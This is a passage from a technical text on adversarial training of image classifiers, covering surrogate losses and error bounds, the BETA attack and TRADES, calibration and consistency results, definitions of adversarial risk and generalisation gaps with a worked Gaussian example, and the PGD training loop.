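When both players use a surrogate, the worst-case cross-entropy, if computed exactly, still bounds the adversarial error, because the proof above compares two maxima and does not require them to occur at the same δ. Robey and colleagues' conclusion that using a surrogate for both players voids all guarantees on the trained classifier's robustness is therefore too strong. In the linear example, the largest cross-entropy is 0.97, or 1.40 after division by log 2. This bounds the true worst-case 0-1 loss of 1, even though the classifier is correct at the δ that maximises the cross-entropy. If training brings the exact worst-case cross-entropy of an example below log 2, no allowed change can make the classifier wrong on it.

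The guarantee no longer holds if we count errors at the maximiser instead of using the value of the loss there. In the linear example, we would count no errors and conclude that the classifier is robust. Most evaluations with PGD count errors this way, since they run the attack on cross-entropy and then check the prediction.

For a deep network, PGD may stop at a point where the loss is below its maximum, so the average of the losses it finds can be lower than the adversarial error and fail to bound it. Reducing the bound also does not always reduce the error. If the average worst-case cross-entropy falls from 2 to 1.5, the adversarial error could fall, stay the same or rise, because both values are too high to rule out any error rate.

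### Giving the adversary its own objective

The remedy that Robey and colleagues propose leaves the learner with cross-entropy and changes only what the adversary maximises:

learner: minimise over θ the average of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ*), y)

adversary: choose δ* in Δ to maximise max_{k≠y} [f_θ(x + δ)_k − f_θ(x + δ)_y]

The adversary maximises the negative margin, which it can increase with gradient steps. Apart from ties, the exact maximiser causes an error whenever any allowed perturbation would. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the learner and the adversary now optimise different quantities.

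The learner's loss in this game, divided by log 2, is still an upper bound on the adversarial error. If some perturbation in Δ causes an error, the margin at δ* is zero or negative, so the cross-entropy at δ* is at least log 2. This bound is at least as tight as the usual one, since the cross-entropy at δ* cannot exceed the maximum over Δ. The bound is 0.92 instead of 0.97 in the linear example, and it would be 0.71 instead of 2.21 with the ten-class outputs.

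Their algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), treats each wrong class separately:

1. For each of the K − 1 wrong classes k, start from some δ_k in the perturbation set.
2. Take a gradient step on δ_k that raises the score of class k relative to the true class, and project the result back into the set.
3. After a fixed number of steps, compare the K − 1 results and return the δ_k with the largest score difference.

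Adversarial training with BETA runs this attack on each training example and then updates θ to lower the cross-entropy at the returned input. On CIFAR-10 every step runs nine attacks instead of one, so training is considerably slower than with PGD. A smoothed version of BETA trains on all nine altered inputs and gives more weight to those with larger score differences.

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. They tested it with five attacks: a single gradient step, PGD with 10 and with 40 steps, BETA with 10 steps, and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table shows the lowest of the five resulting accuracies. The best checkpoint is the one that did best on held-out validation data. MART is an earlier method that puts more weight on misclassified examples.

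| Training method | Clean, best checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Clean, last checkpoint | Under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 83.21% | 39.45% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 77.20% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 85.30% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 81.72% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA training beats PGD training by 0.7 points under attack and 1.7 points on clean images. These gains are modest for a method that needs much more computation. At the last checkpoint, the advantage under attack grows to 4.7 points because the PGD-trained network shows robust overfitting and the BETA-trained one hardly does. If the objection explained most of the weakness of adversarial training, we would expect a larger difference at the best checkpoint too.

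The choice of attack matters for such comparisons. On the last PGD-trained checkpoint, APGD reduced accuracy to 42.62%, while the simpler PGD with 40 steps reduced it to 39.45%. Using APGD alone would have overstated that network's robustness by about three percentage points.

BETA can also be used only to test a model's robustness. On nine models from the RobustBench ranking, a 30-step BETA attack gave accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 points above those of AutoAttack, the ranking's standard combination of four attacks, and ran about five times faster on average. But APGD-T, an existing attack that also targets each wrong class in turn, was at least as strong as BETA on all nine. The benefit therefore seems to come from this targeting, which was already used in robustness testing.

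### Calibration and consistency

Minimising a surrogate loss that is an upper bound on the error limits the error, but may not minimise it. A surrogate is called consistent if, for every distribution D, the error of a sequence of classifiers approaches its lowest achievable value whenever their average surrogate loss does.

Calibration is the corresponding property at one input. For a fixed input x and a fixed probability that its label is +1, a surrogate is calibrated if bringing its expected value close to the minimum also brings the expected 0-1 loss close to its minimum. For clean error, calibration and consistency are equivalent when any function may serve as the classifier. A loss φ(m) is convex if its curve between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. A convex loss has both properties exactly when it is differentiable at m = 0 and has a negative slope there.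 The hinge and two-class cross-entropy losses meet these conditions.

This breaks down under attack because the adversarial loss at x also depends on the scores around x, so one cannot choose the best score for each input separately. Convexity adds a problem of its own. For any score a, it implies

½φ(a) + ½φ(−a) ≥ φ(0)

The left side is the expected loss of the score a when both labels are equally likely, so no score does better than zero at such an input. This is harmless without an adversary, since every prediction there is wrong half the time, but an adversary can change the sign of a score near zero by moving the input slightly.

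In a counterexample that Frank takes from Meunier and colleagues (2022), a classifier has almost the lowest possible worst-case cross-entropy but an adversarial error of 100%. The classes +1 and −1 are equally common, and the inputs of both are spread evenly over a ball of radius ε around the origin. The classifier gives the signed score 0.01 everywhere except at the origin, where it gives −0.01. The adversary can move every input of class +1 to the origin and can give every input of class −1 a positive score, so every input is misclassified. A classifier that always predicts +1 has an adversarial error of only 50%. The first classifier's worst-case cross-entropy is nevertheless 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. Shrinking both scores towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

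The ramp loss does not have this defect. With ρ = 1, the first classifier has a worst-case ramp loss of exactly 1 on every example, whereas a constant score of 1 has an average loss of 0.5. Frank reports a general rule, proved with Niles-Weed, that a loss φ is consistent for adversarial error under every distribution if and only if, when both labels are equally likely, some score has an expected loss strictly below φ(0). No convex loss meets this condition. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^m) is not convex but also fails, because φ(a) and φ(−a) always average to φ(0). Shifting it to 1/(1 + e^(m−τ)) with a positive τ fixes this.

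These results allow any measurable function as a classifier, but the theory is less favourable for restricted classes, such as linear classifiers or small networks. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) showed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers, while some shifted ramp and sigmoid losses are. They also claimed that calibration made those losses consistent. Awasthi and colleagues proved that this does not follow, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrigendum. According to Awasthi and colleagues, no continuous surrogate is consistent in these classes without assumptions about the distribution. The ramp loss is consistent for linear classifiers if one of them attains the lowest surrogate loss and some general conditions also hold.

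Awasthi and colleagues found that convex losses are not calibrated for generalised linear models or networks with one hidden layer, even when one takes their worst case over δ, as adversarial training normally does. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extended these negative results to a weaker notion of calibration. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) concerns bounds on how far the adversarial error is above its minimum, given how far the surrogate loss is above its own. It proved that no useful bound of this kind holds across all distributions for linear classifiers and one-hidden-layer networks when the surrogate is a worst-case convex loss or a worst-case symmetric loss such as the sigmoid.

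### When convex losses do work

The counterexamples need special distributions, and Frank considers them atypical. If the inputs have a probability density and any measurable function may serve as the classifier, a loss such as the hinge or two-class cross-entropy is consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is essentially unique. Equivalently, some optimal attack must produce data in which almost no inputs are equally likely to have either label.

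For example, suppose two equally common classes have inputs that are normally distributed on a line, with standard deviation 1 and means 1 apart. The optimal adversary shifts each class towards the other by ε. For ε below 0.5, the two shifted distributions still differ, and convex losses are consistent. At ε = 0.5 they coincide, so both labels are equally likely at every point and convex losses are no longer consistent.

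Frank also bounds how quickly the adversarial error approaches its minimum. If the lowest achievable adversarial error is zero, as it is when the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, the lowest achievable surrogate loss is also zero, and the adversarial error is at most the worst-case surrogate loss divided by φ(0). Convex losses therefore work in this case. With label noise, the bound depends on how far the label probabilities stay from one half after an optimal attack. If they are always 1/4 or 3/4, the adversarial error exceeds its minimum by at most 5.2 times the excess hinge loss, or about 20 times the excess cross-entropy. With an excess cross-entropy of 0.01, the adversarial error is therefore at most about 20 percentage points above its minimum. Frank leaves open whether smaller factors are possible.

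Using such a bound requires knowing the lowest achievable surrogate loss. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to compute it for cross-entropy and any number of classes. For a finite set of examples, this is a convex optimisation problem with finitely many variables. No classifier, whatever its architecture, can achieve a lower worst-case loss on those examples than the computed minimum. The difference between a network's worst-case loss and this minimum is therefore the most that better training could still remove, although the minimum does not establish consistency.

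### TRADES

A different way to change the loss is to separate accuracy from stability. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that an example can count as an adversarial error for two reasons. Either the classifier already gets the clean input wrong, or it gets the clean input right but an allowed change leads to a wrong prediction. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each. In its usual form for several classes, it minimises the average of

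−log p_θ(x)_y + β · max_{δ∈Δ} KL(p_θ(x) ‖ p_θ(x + δ))

Here p_θ(x) is the vector of softmax probabilities and β is a positive weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k/q_k) measures how far q is from p and is zero when they are equal.

The plain worst-case loss compares the prediction on the altered input with the true label and has no separate clean term. In TRADES, the label appears only in the clean term, and the adversary tries to move the probabilities away from their clean values, whether or not those were right. If a classifier gives the same wrong probabilities throughout the perturbation set, the TRADES adversary cannot increase the loss, and only the clean term is large. Raising β gives stability more weight relative to clean accuracy.

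TRADES also lacks the simple error bound that worst-case cross-entropy provides. Suppose that, with two classes, the true class has probability 0.51 on the clean input and 0.49 after the worst change. The clean cross-entropy is 0.673 and the divergence is 0.0008, so with β = 5 the objective is 0.677, which is below log 2 even though the example is an adversarial error. The worst-case cross-entropy is −log 0.49 = 0.713, which is above log 2, as it must be for an adversarial error. For two classes and β = 5, dividing the TRADES objective by about 0.61, instead of log 2 ≈ 0.69, still gives a bound on the adversarial error.

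Robey and colleagues describe TRADES as an attempt at approximate calibration and argue that its divergence term prevents full calibration. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, with the weight set to 5, the best TRADES checkpoint had an accuracy of 81.64% on clean data and at most 43.34% under the strongest of the five attacks. Ordinary PGD training reached 83.71% and 43.64%, so the separate clean term in TRADES improved neither figure in that experiment.

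## Writing the two adversarial risks and defining the generalisation gap

### The two risks and the training objective

With the classifier, the perturbation set Δ and the loss ℓ in place, the adversarial loss of f_θ on one example is the largest value of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ. Its average over the distribution D is the population adversarial risk, and its average over the sample S is the empirical adversarial risk:

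R(θ) = E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

R̂_S(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{δᵢ∈Δ} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

With the 0-1 loss, R(θ) is the probability that a fresh example has a robust margin of zero or less, and R̂_S(θ) is the fraction of training examples with such a margin. At ε = 0, both equal the ordinary risks. Neither adversarial risk can be lower than the corresponding ordinary risk, because Δ contains δ = 0.

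In *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) prove a limit on how far R(θ) can exceed the clean risk. If the loss changes by at most *a* per unit of change in a signed score, and the score changes by at most *b* per unit of ℓ∞ distance, then R(θ) exceeds the clean risk by at most *ab*ε. For the hinge loss and a linear score w·x, this limit is ε‖w‖₁, the most the adversary can lower the margin.

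Adversarial training minimises the empirical adversarial risk:

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ max_{δᵢ∈Δ} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, written for a finite sample.

### The learner commits first

The formula also fixes the order of choices. The learner chooses θ first, and the adversary, who knows θ and the true labels, then chooses a separate δ for each example. In the setting of Yin and colleagues, the learner receives unaltered training examples, and the adversary sees the classifier only after training. During training, the learner therefore computes the attacks itself, simulating what the adversary will later do to new inputs.

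The order makes a difference. Suppose there is one training example and the learner can choose between two classifiers. Classifier A makes an error only if the adversary shifts the input by +ε, and classifier B only if the shift is −ε. When the learner commits first, the adversary picks the shift that defeats the chosen classifier, and the 0-1 loss is 1. If the adversary had to commit first, the learner would pick the classifier that withstands that shift, and the loss would be 0. In general, letting the adversary go first can never raise the value of the game:

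max_δ min_θ L(θ, δ) ≤ min_θ max_δ L(θ, δ)

A fixed collection of adversarial examples therefore cannot replace the inner maximum. If someone computes the δᵢ once against an earlier network and trains on the altered inputs, the average loss on them is only a lower bound on R̂_S(θ), because those δᵢ need not maximise the loss at the new θ.

### A budget for each example, or one for the whole sample

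The objective contains n separate maxima, but one can equally well think of a single adversary who alters the whole sample at once. Write Lᵢ(δᵢ) for the loss on example i after the change δᵢ. Then

Σᵢ max_{δᵢ∈Δ} Lᵢ(δᵢ) = max_{δ₁,…,δₙ∈Δ} Σᵢ Lᵢ(δᵢ)

The right side cannot exceed the left, because each term is at most its own maximum, whatever changes the adversary picks. The left side cannot exceed the right either, because the adversary can pick the worst change for every example at once, provided each example has its own budget.

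For the population risk, the adversary needs a rule that assigns a change to every possible example, and the expectation is defined only if the worst-case loss is a measurable function of the example. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that this loss may not be measurable for very irregular classifiers, but Liu and colleagues show that a measurable worst-case rule exists whenever the loss and the classifier are continuous. R(θ) is then the ordinary risk of f_θ under the shifted distribution obtained by applying this rule to examples from D.

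This links to distributionally robust optimisation, in which the adversary picks a whole distribution close to D. Closeness usually means a small Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. W₁ is the average length of the moves, and W_∞ is the longest. Liu and colleagues prove, for continuous losses and classifiers, that R(θ) equals the highest ordinary risk over all distributions that keep the labels unchanged and lie within a W_∞ distance of ε from D in each class. Replacing W_∞ with W₁ would limit only the average move, so the adversary could move some examples further by moving others less.

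The earlier four-point example shows how much this matters. Its inputs fail under ℓ∞ changes of 0.1, 0.133, 0.35 and 0.4, so a limit of 0.2 for each example allows two errors. If the limit of 0.2 applies to the average instead, the changes can total 0.8, and the adversary can cause three errors with a total of only 0.583. (An adversary who may move part of an example's probability could use the remaining 0.217 to move 54% of the last example's, for an error of about 89%.) If all four examples have to share a total of 0.2, as in the support vector machine result of Xu and colleagues, the adversary can cause only one error. A shared limit can therefore allow more or fewer errors than separate limits, depending on its size, and we can infer little about robustness under one kind of limit from a figure measured under the other.

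García Trillos and García Trillos put both kinds into one formula, in which the adversary maximises the risk minus the total penalty for moving the inputs. A penalty that is zero up to distance ε and infinite beyond it gives adversarial training. One that rises gradually discourages large changes without forbidding them.

An adversary might also have to use the same δ for every input, such as a fixed pattern stuck on a camera lens. The maximum is then outside the average, and the two can no longer be swapped. According to *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* (Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, 2022), this is the case that makes min-max learning hard to analyse in general. The standard tools still apply if the maximum can move inside the expectation. Adversarial training with a separate δ for each input meets this condition, so it is ordinary empirical risk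 minimisation with an unusual loss, and general facts about empirical risk minimisation apply to it.

### Four versions of the gap

The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk, so a positive gap means that the sample gives too favourable a picture. It comes in four versions, and theorems about one do not automatically hold for the others:

| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
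| At a fixed θ | R(θ) − R̂_S(θ) |
| At the trained parameters | R(θ̂) − R̂_S(θ̂) |
| Expected | E_S [ R(θ̂) − R̂_S(θ̂) ] |
| Largest over all parameters | sup_θ [ R(θ) − R̂_S(θ) ] |

The robust generalisation gap, without further qualification, means the gap at the trained parameters θ̂. It concerns the classifier that someone will use, and it varies with the sample. The expected gap averages over this variation and any randomness in the training procedure. It is used in results based on stability, meaning how little θ̂ changes when one training example changes. Rademacher arguments bound the supremum over parameters because it is at least as large as the gap at θ̂ for any training procedure. The supremum can be much larger than that gap, since it includes parameters that no sensible procedure would return.

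Both terms in the generalisation gap must use the same loss and perturbation set. Subtracting a training cross-entropy from a test error, or an error at ε = 4/255 from one at 8/255, does not give a generalisation gap.

The gap can be large for deep networks. Yin and colleagues cite a residual network on CIFAR-10 that, after PGD training, reached about 96% accuracy on adversarially altered training images but only 47% on altered test images. Under the 0-1 loss, the gap is about 0.49.

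Sometimes a gap is unavoidable. More, Das and colleagues (2026) prove this for regression with squared loss in *Does Order Matter*. Let σ² be the noise variance of the labels and suppose that the prediction changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance. If the clean training loss is r, no allowed change can raise the training loss above (√r + Lε)², while no predictor has a population loss below σ². The gap is therefore at least

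σ² − (√r + Lε)²

For example, with σ² = 0.25, r = 0.01 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. A smooth predictor that fits noisy labels with an error below the noise level must therefore do worse on fresh data than on its training data, with or without an adversary. The bound is uninformative once Lε is large, and it does not transfer directly to classification.

### The average gap is zero at a fixed θ but not at a minimiser

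If θ does not depend on the sample, every training example has the same expected adversarial loss, R(θ). The average of n such losses has the same expectation:

E_S [ R̂_S(θ) ] = (1/n) Σᵢ E [ max_{δᵢ∈Δ} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ] = R(θ)

So the gap at a fixed θ averages zero over samples, however strong the adversary is. This argument requires the adversary to choose a perturbation for each example separately. If all examples had to share one δ, the adversary could fit δ to the particular sample, and R̂_S(θ) would on average be at least as high as the population risk.

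Training breaks the argument because θ̂ depends on S. Let θ_S be an exact minimiser of R̂_S, and let θ* minimise the population risk R over the same set of parameters. By definition R̂_S(θ_S) ≤ R̂_S(θ*) for every sample. Averaging over samples turns the right side into R(θ*), since θ* is fixed. And R(θ*) ≤ R(θ_S), again for every sample, because θ* has the lowest population risk. Together:

E_S [ R̂_S(θ_S) ] ≤ R(θ*) ≤ E_S [ R(θ_S) ]

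The expected gap of an exact minimiser is therefore never negative. The first inequality holds because the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the average, a rule that Ozdaglar and colleagues use for ordinary minimisation problems.

This is a weaker statement than it may appear. On a single lucky sample the gap can still be negative. The result also holds only for the loss that θ_S minimises, so an exact minimiser of worst-case cross-entropy need not have a positive expected gap in adversarial error. And a real training run stops somewhere short of the minimum, where the proof does not apply. (A perverse procedure that returned the parameters with the highest empirical risk would have an expected gap of zero or less, by the same argument with the signs reversed.)

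### A case with a known population risk

With a simple enough distribution D, one can compute both risks. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

x = y·μ + z

where z is standard Gaussian noise in d = 100 dimensions and every coordinate of μ is 0.2. The sample has n = 25 examples, and the adversary may change each coordinate by at most ε = 0.1. The classifier predicts the sign of ŵ·x, where ŵ is the average of the 25 vectors yᵢxᵢ. This is a simple estimator of μ and not the solution of the min-max problem, but it is a trained classifier all the same, because it depends on S.

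For any fixed w, the margin y w·x of a fresh example has a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, and the adversary lowers it by ε‖w‖₁. Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the population errors are

clean: Φ( −w·μ / ‖w‖₂ )

adversarial: Φ( −(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ )

Each coordinate of ŵ is normal with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1/√25 = 0.2. In 100 dimensions, the sums over coordinates stay fairly close to their means, so one can use the means:

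1. ŵ·μ is about 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4.
2. ‖ŵ‖₂² is about 100 × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 8, so ‖ŵ‖₂ is about 2.83.
3. The average absolute value of a coordinate is 0.2333, so ‖ŵ‖₁ is about 23.3 and the adversary lowers each margin by about 2.33.

The population clean error is then Φ(−4/2.83) = Φ(−1.41) = 0.079, and the population adversarial error is Φ(−1.67/2.83) = Φ(−0.59) = 0.278.

The training errors need a separate calculation because ŵ depends on the training examples. Given ŵ, the vector yᵢxᵢ is normal with mean ŵ, not μ, and variance 1 − 1/n = 0.96 in each coordinate. The margin of a training example therefore has mean ‖ŵ‖₂² = 8 and standard deviation √0.96 × 2.83 = 2.77. The expected clean training error is Φ(−8/2.77) = Φ(−2.89) = 0.002, and the expected adversarial training error is Φ(−5.67/2.77) = Φ(−2.04) = 0.020.

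| Error of ŵ | Training | Population | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.002 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| Adversarial | 0.020 | 0.278 | 0.257 |

These values are averages over many samples, and replacing the sums by their means changes them by at most a few thousandths. In any one sample of 25 examples, the training error is a multiple of 0.04. The average number of training examples misclassified under attack is about 0.5 per sample.

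The training margins are too high because each example contributes 1/25 of itself to ŵ. Multiplying the example's noise by the copy of it in ŵ adds about d/n = 4 to its margin, which doubles the mean from 4 to 8. This increase is the same with and without an adversary, yet the robust gap is more than three times the clean one because of the shape of the normal curve. The attack moves the mean margin towards zero by a little over 0.8 standard deviations on both training and fresh examples. On training examples this shift happens far out in the tail and raises the error by 2 percentage points, while on fresh examples it happens near the middle of the curve and raises the error by 20.

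The result depends on the loss. With the linear loss −y w·x, the adversary adds exactly ε‖w‖₁ to the loss of every example, in both the training set and the population, so this term cancels in the gap. The robust gap therefore equals the clean gap, which is 4, for every ε. A large robust gap in error does not by itself show that the scores overfit more under attack.

### How much of the error is avoidable

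An adversarial error of 0.278 may be poor or excellent, depending on what is possible. The excess risk R(θ̂) − R(θ*) compares the trained classifier with the best one in its class. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, split it into four terms by adding and subtracting empirical risks:

R(θ̂) − R(θ*) = [R(θ̂) − R̂_S(θ̂)] + [R̂_S(θ̂) − R̂_S(θ_S)] + [R̂_S(θ_S) − R̂_S(θ*)] + [R̂_S(θ*) − R(θ*)]

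The first bracket is the generalisation gap, and the second is the optimisation error, which is the amount by which the empirical risk at the end of training exceeds its minimum. The difference R̂_S(θ_S) − R̂_S(θ*) is never positive, because θ_S minimises R̂_S. The last bracket is the sampling error at θ*, which averages zero because θ* does not depend on the sample. On average, then, the excess risk is at most the generalisation gap plus the optimisation error, so a procedure that keeps both small has an average risk close to that of the best classifier in its class.

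We can compute all four terms in the Gaussian example if the class contains every linear classifier w. The adversary reduces the useful signal in each coordinate from 0.2 to at most 0.1, so w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ is at most 0.1‖w‖₁, which is at most 0.1 × √100 × ‖w‖₂ = ‖w‖₂. Equal positive weights reach this bound, so R(θ*) = Φ(−1) = 0.159.

The lowest empirical error is almost certainly zero. With 25 examples in 100 dimensions, there is a w that gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. The shortest such w typically has a Euclidean length of about 0.4. Then ε‖w‖₁ is at most 0.1 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.4, so all robust margins are positive.

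| Term | Average value for ŵ |
|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | 0.257 |
| Optimisation error | 0.020 |
| R̂_S(θ_S) − R̂_S(θ*) | −0.159 |
| Sampling error at θ* | 0 |
| Excess risk | 0.119 |

(The terms add up to 0.118 because of rounding.) The gap is more than twice the excess risk. Most of it arises because ŵ has a lower training error than even the best classifier can achieve on fresh data. More data could reduce the error by far less than the gap of 0.257, since even unlimited data cannot bring a linear classifier's error below 0.159.

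### The lowest risk any classifier can reach

A different kind of classifier might do better than the best linear one. Let R* be the lowest adversarial risk over all measurable classifiers. The population risk of the trained parameters is then

R(θ̂) = R* + [R(θ*) − R*] + [R(θ̂) − R(θ*)]

where the middle term, the approximation error, is the price of restricting the class. A larger class lowers this price but gives training more room to fit the particular sample.

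In the Gaussian example the approximation error is zero. Suppose the adversary always shifts every coordinate by 0.1 towards the other class. The shifted inputs are still Gaussian, but their means are 2 apart instead of 4, so every classifier has an error of at least Φ(−1) = 0.159 on them. An adversary free to choose any allowed shift can cause at least as much error, so R* is at least 0.159. The linear classifier with equal weights attains this bound.

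Without such a distribution, the approximation error is harder to control. Liu and colleagues bound the combined effect of approximation and generalisation for neural networks, measured against the best function of smoothness α. For losses such as the hinge, their bound can shrink as fast as n^(−α/(2d+3α)), up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 100 and α = 2, the exponent is about −0.01, so a thousand times more data would lower the bound by only about 6%. The result guarantees convergence, but for inputs with many dimensions it gives no useful estimate of how much data is needed.

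García Trillos and García Trillos approach R* from below. Their method, introduced for cross-entropy in the section on losses, works on a finite set of examples. It assigns each example i a number ψᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability that a classifier can guarantee to the example's true class under every allowed change. If the adversary can move several examples with different labels to the same point, their ψ values must sum to at most 1, because the classifier gives only one set of probabilities at that point. Minimising the average of −log ψᵢ under these constraints yields the lowest possible worst-case cross-entropy. Minimising the average of 1 − ψᵢ does the same for a version of the 0-1 loss that penalises a classifier for the probability it gives to wrong classes.

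In the four-point example at ε = 0.25, the adversary can move only (0.5, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.8) to the same input. Their ψ values can sum to at most 1, so the lowest possible error is 1/4 and the lowest average cross-entropy is (2 log 2)/4 = 0.35. At ε = 0.4, the adversary can also make (0.1, 0.8) coincide with (−0.6, 0.1). The lowest error stays at 1/4, because a classifier can misclassify (0.1, 0.8) and still classify the other three points correctly. But setting ψ = 0 for (0.1, 0.8) makes the cross-entropy infinite. The average cross-entropy is lowest with ψ = 1/3 for (0.1, 0.8) and 2/3 for each of the two points it can coincide with, which raises the minimum to 0.48.

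The 0-1 bound is also valid for cross-entropy, since −log ψ ≥ 1 − ψ, but it is weaker, as these numbers show. García Trillos and García Trillos computed both bounds on 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. To save time, they considered interactions among only two or three classes at a time. This still gives a valid lower bound, and it changed the values little at small ε. At large ε in the ℓ∞ norm, their solver did not finish for cross-entropy.

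These computations give a bound on R̂_S for the given sample, but the bound tends to be too low for the population, again because the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the average. The Gaussian example is an extreme case. Two of its training examples with different labels practically always differ by far more than 0.2 in some coordinate, so the adversary cannot move any such pair to the same point. The bound from the sample is then zero, although no classifier has a population adversarial error below 0.159. So a bound of zero on a small sample of high-dimensional data is not evidence that perfect robustness is attainable.

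### Three other quantities that people call gaps

The clean train-test gap of θ̂ is the ordinary generalisation gap, with ε = 0 in both terms. For ŵ it is 0.077, less than a third of the robust gap. A small clean gap therefore does not guarantee a small robust gap, even for the same classifier and sample.

The adversarial test error minus the clean test error measures a classifier's vulnerability to attack. It is the proportion of test inputs that the classifier gets right when they are clean but wrong when they are attacked. For ŵ, this difference is 0.278 − 0.079 = 0.199. More training data need not remove it. Even the best linear classifier θ*, whose robust generalisation gap averages zero, has a clean error of Φ(−2) = 0.023 and an adversarial error of 0.159, a difference of 0.136.

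Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) define another quantity, the cross generalization gap, as the clean test loss of an adversarially trained model minus that of a normally trained one. Their paper, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, shows that this gap can grow with the sample size. Its main results concern linear classifiers with the loss −y w·x and each weight at most W in absolute value.

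Their training problem has a simple solution, shown here for the Gaussian example with W = 1. Normal training maximises w·ŵ, so each weight becomes +1 or −1, matching the sign of ŵ_j. Adversarial training maximises w·ŵ − ε‖w‖₁, which gives the same weight when |ŵ_j| is above ε and zero when it is below ε. How much adversarial training raises the clean loss therefore depends on which weights it sets to zero.

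With few examples, ŵ_j is so noisy that many of the dropped weights would have had the wrong sign, so dropping them does little harm. As n grows, a larger share of the dropped weights would have had the right sign, and the harm increases. Once ŵ_j is reliably close to 0.2, it hardly ever falls below 0.1, so almost no weights are dropped and the harm disappears. The table uses the same large-d approximation as before.

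| n | Extra clean loss from adversarial training | Clean error, normal training | Clean error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.16 | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 2.29 | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| 625 | 0.12 | 2.28% | 2.31% |

Going from 25 to 100 examples doubles the difference in loss. Chen and colleagues prove that the difference rises at first and eventually falls whenever ε is below every positive coordinate of μ. For this example, their theorem guarantees the rise up to n = 37. If ε exceeds every coordinate, the difference keeps growing towards a finite limit, because adversarial training eventually sets every weight to zero. Chen and colleagues give this limit as 2Wμ_j per coordinate, which would require the weight to change sign. The limit should be Wμ_j, since a weight of zero is better for the learner than one with the wrong sign, but the factor of two does not change the direction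 of the trend.

Their theorem also states that the difference in loss is never negative, and they conclude that adversarial training must lower standard accuracy. The table does not support that conclusion for the 0-1 error. At n = 25 the adversarially trained classifier makes fewer clean errors, although its clean loss is higher. This is because the linear loss rewards large scores, and dropping weights makes scores smaller. The prediction depends only on the sign of the score, so it improves when noisy weights are dropped. The difference in clean error still grows with n, from −1.0 percentage points at 25 examples to about +0.5 at 100.

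Regression gives mixed results too. In simulations with one input variable and squared loss, Chen and colleagues found that when the inputs were normally distributed, the difference kept growing as the training set grew to 20 examples, even at ε = 0.05. With whole-number inputs drawn from a shifted Poisson distribution, it shrank for small ε and grew for large ε. Whether more data helps an adversarially trained model catch up on clean inputs therefore depends on ε and the distribution, and cannot be determined from the model's robust generalisation gap alone.

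## Solving the min-max problem

### The training loop

No efficient method finds the exact inner maximum for every deep network, so adversarial training alternates between an approximate attack and an ordinary training step. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, describes essentially this loop:

1. Draw a batch of examples from S.
2. For each example, search for the δᵢ in Δ that maximises the loss at the current θ.
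3. Hold these δᵢ fixed and compute the gradient, with respect to θ, of the average loss on the altered examples.
4. Move θ a small step against this gradient.
5. Discard the δᵢ and go back to step 1.

The worst δᵢ depends on θ, so each new θ requires a new attack. Step 3 nevertheless treats each δᵢ as a constant when computing the gradient. Danskin's theorem, discussed below, gives conditions under which this yields the correct gradient.

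### Projected gradient descent

The usual search in step 2 is PGD. Let u be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed at x + δ, and let α be the step size. Under an ℓ∞ limit, one PGD step is

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(u), −ε, ε)

where clip sets any coordinate outside the range from −ε to ε to the nearer end. Under an ℓ2 limit, it is

δ ← Π(δ + α·u/‖u‖₂)

where Π shortens any vector longer than ε to length ε and leaves the others alone. In both cases the step is the change of size α that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear. For images, one also clips x + δ to the range from 0 to 1. This only moves coordinates back towards x, so δ stays within its limit. The name is misleading, as Cevher points out, because the adversary climbs.

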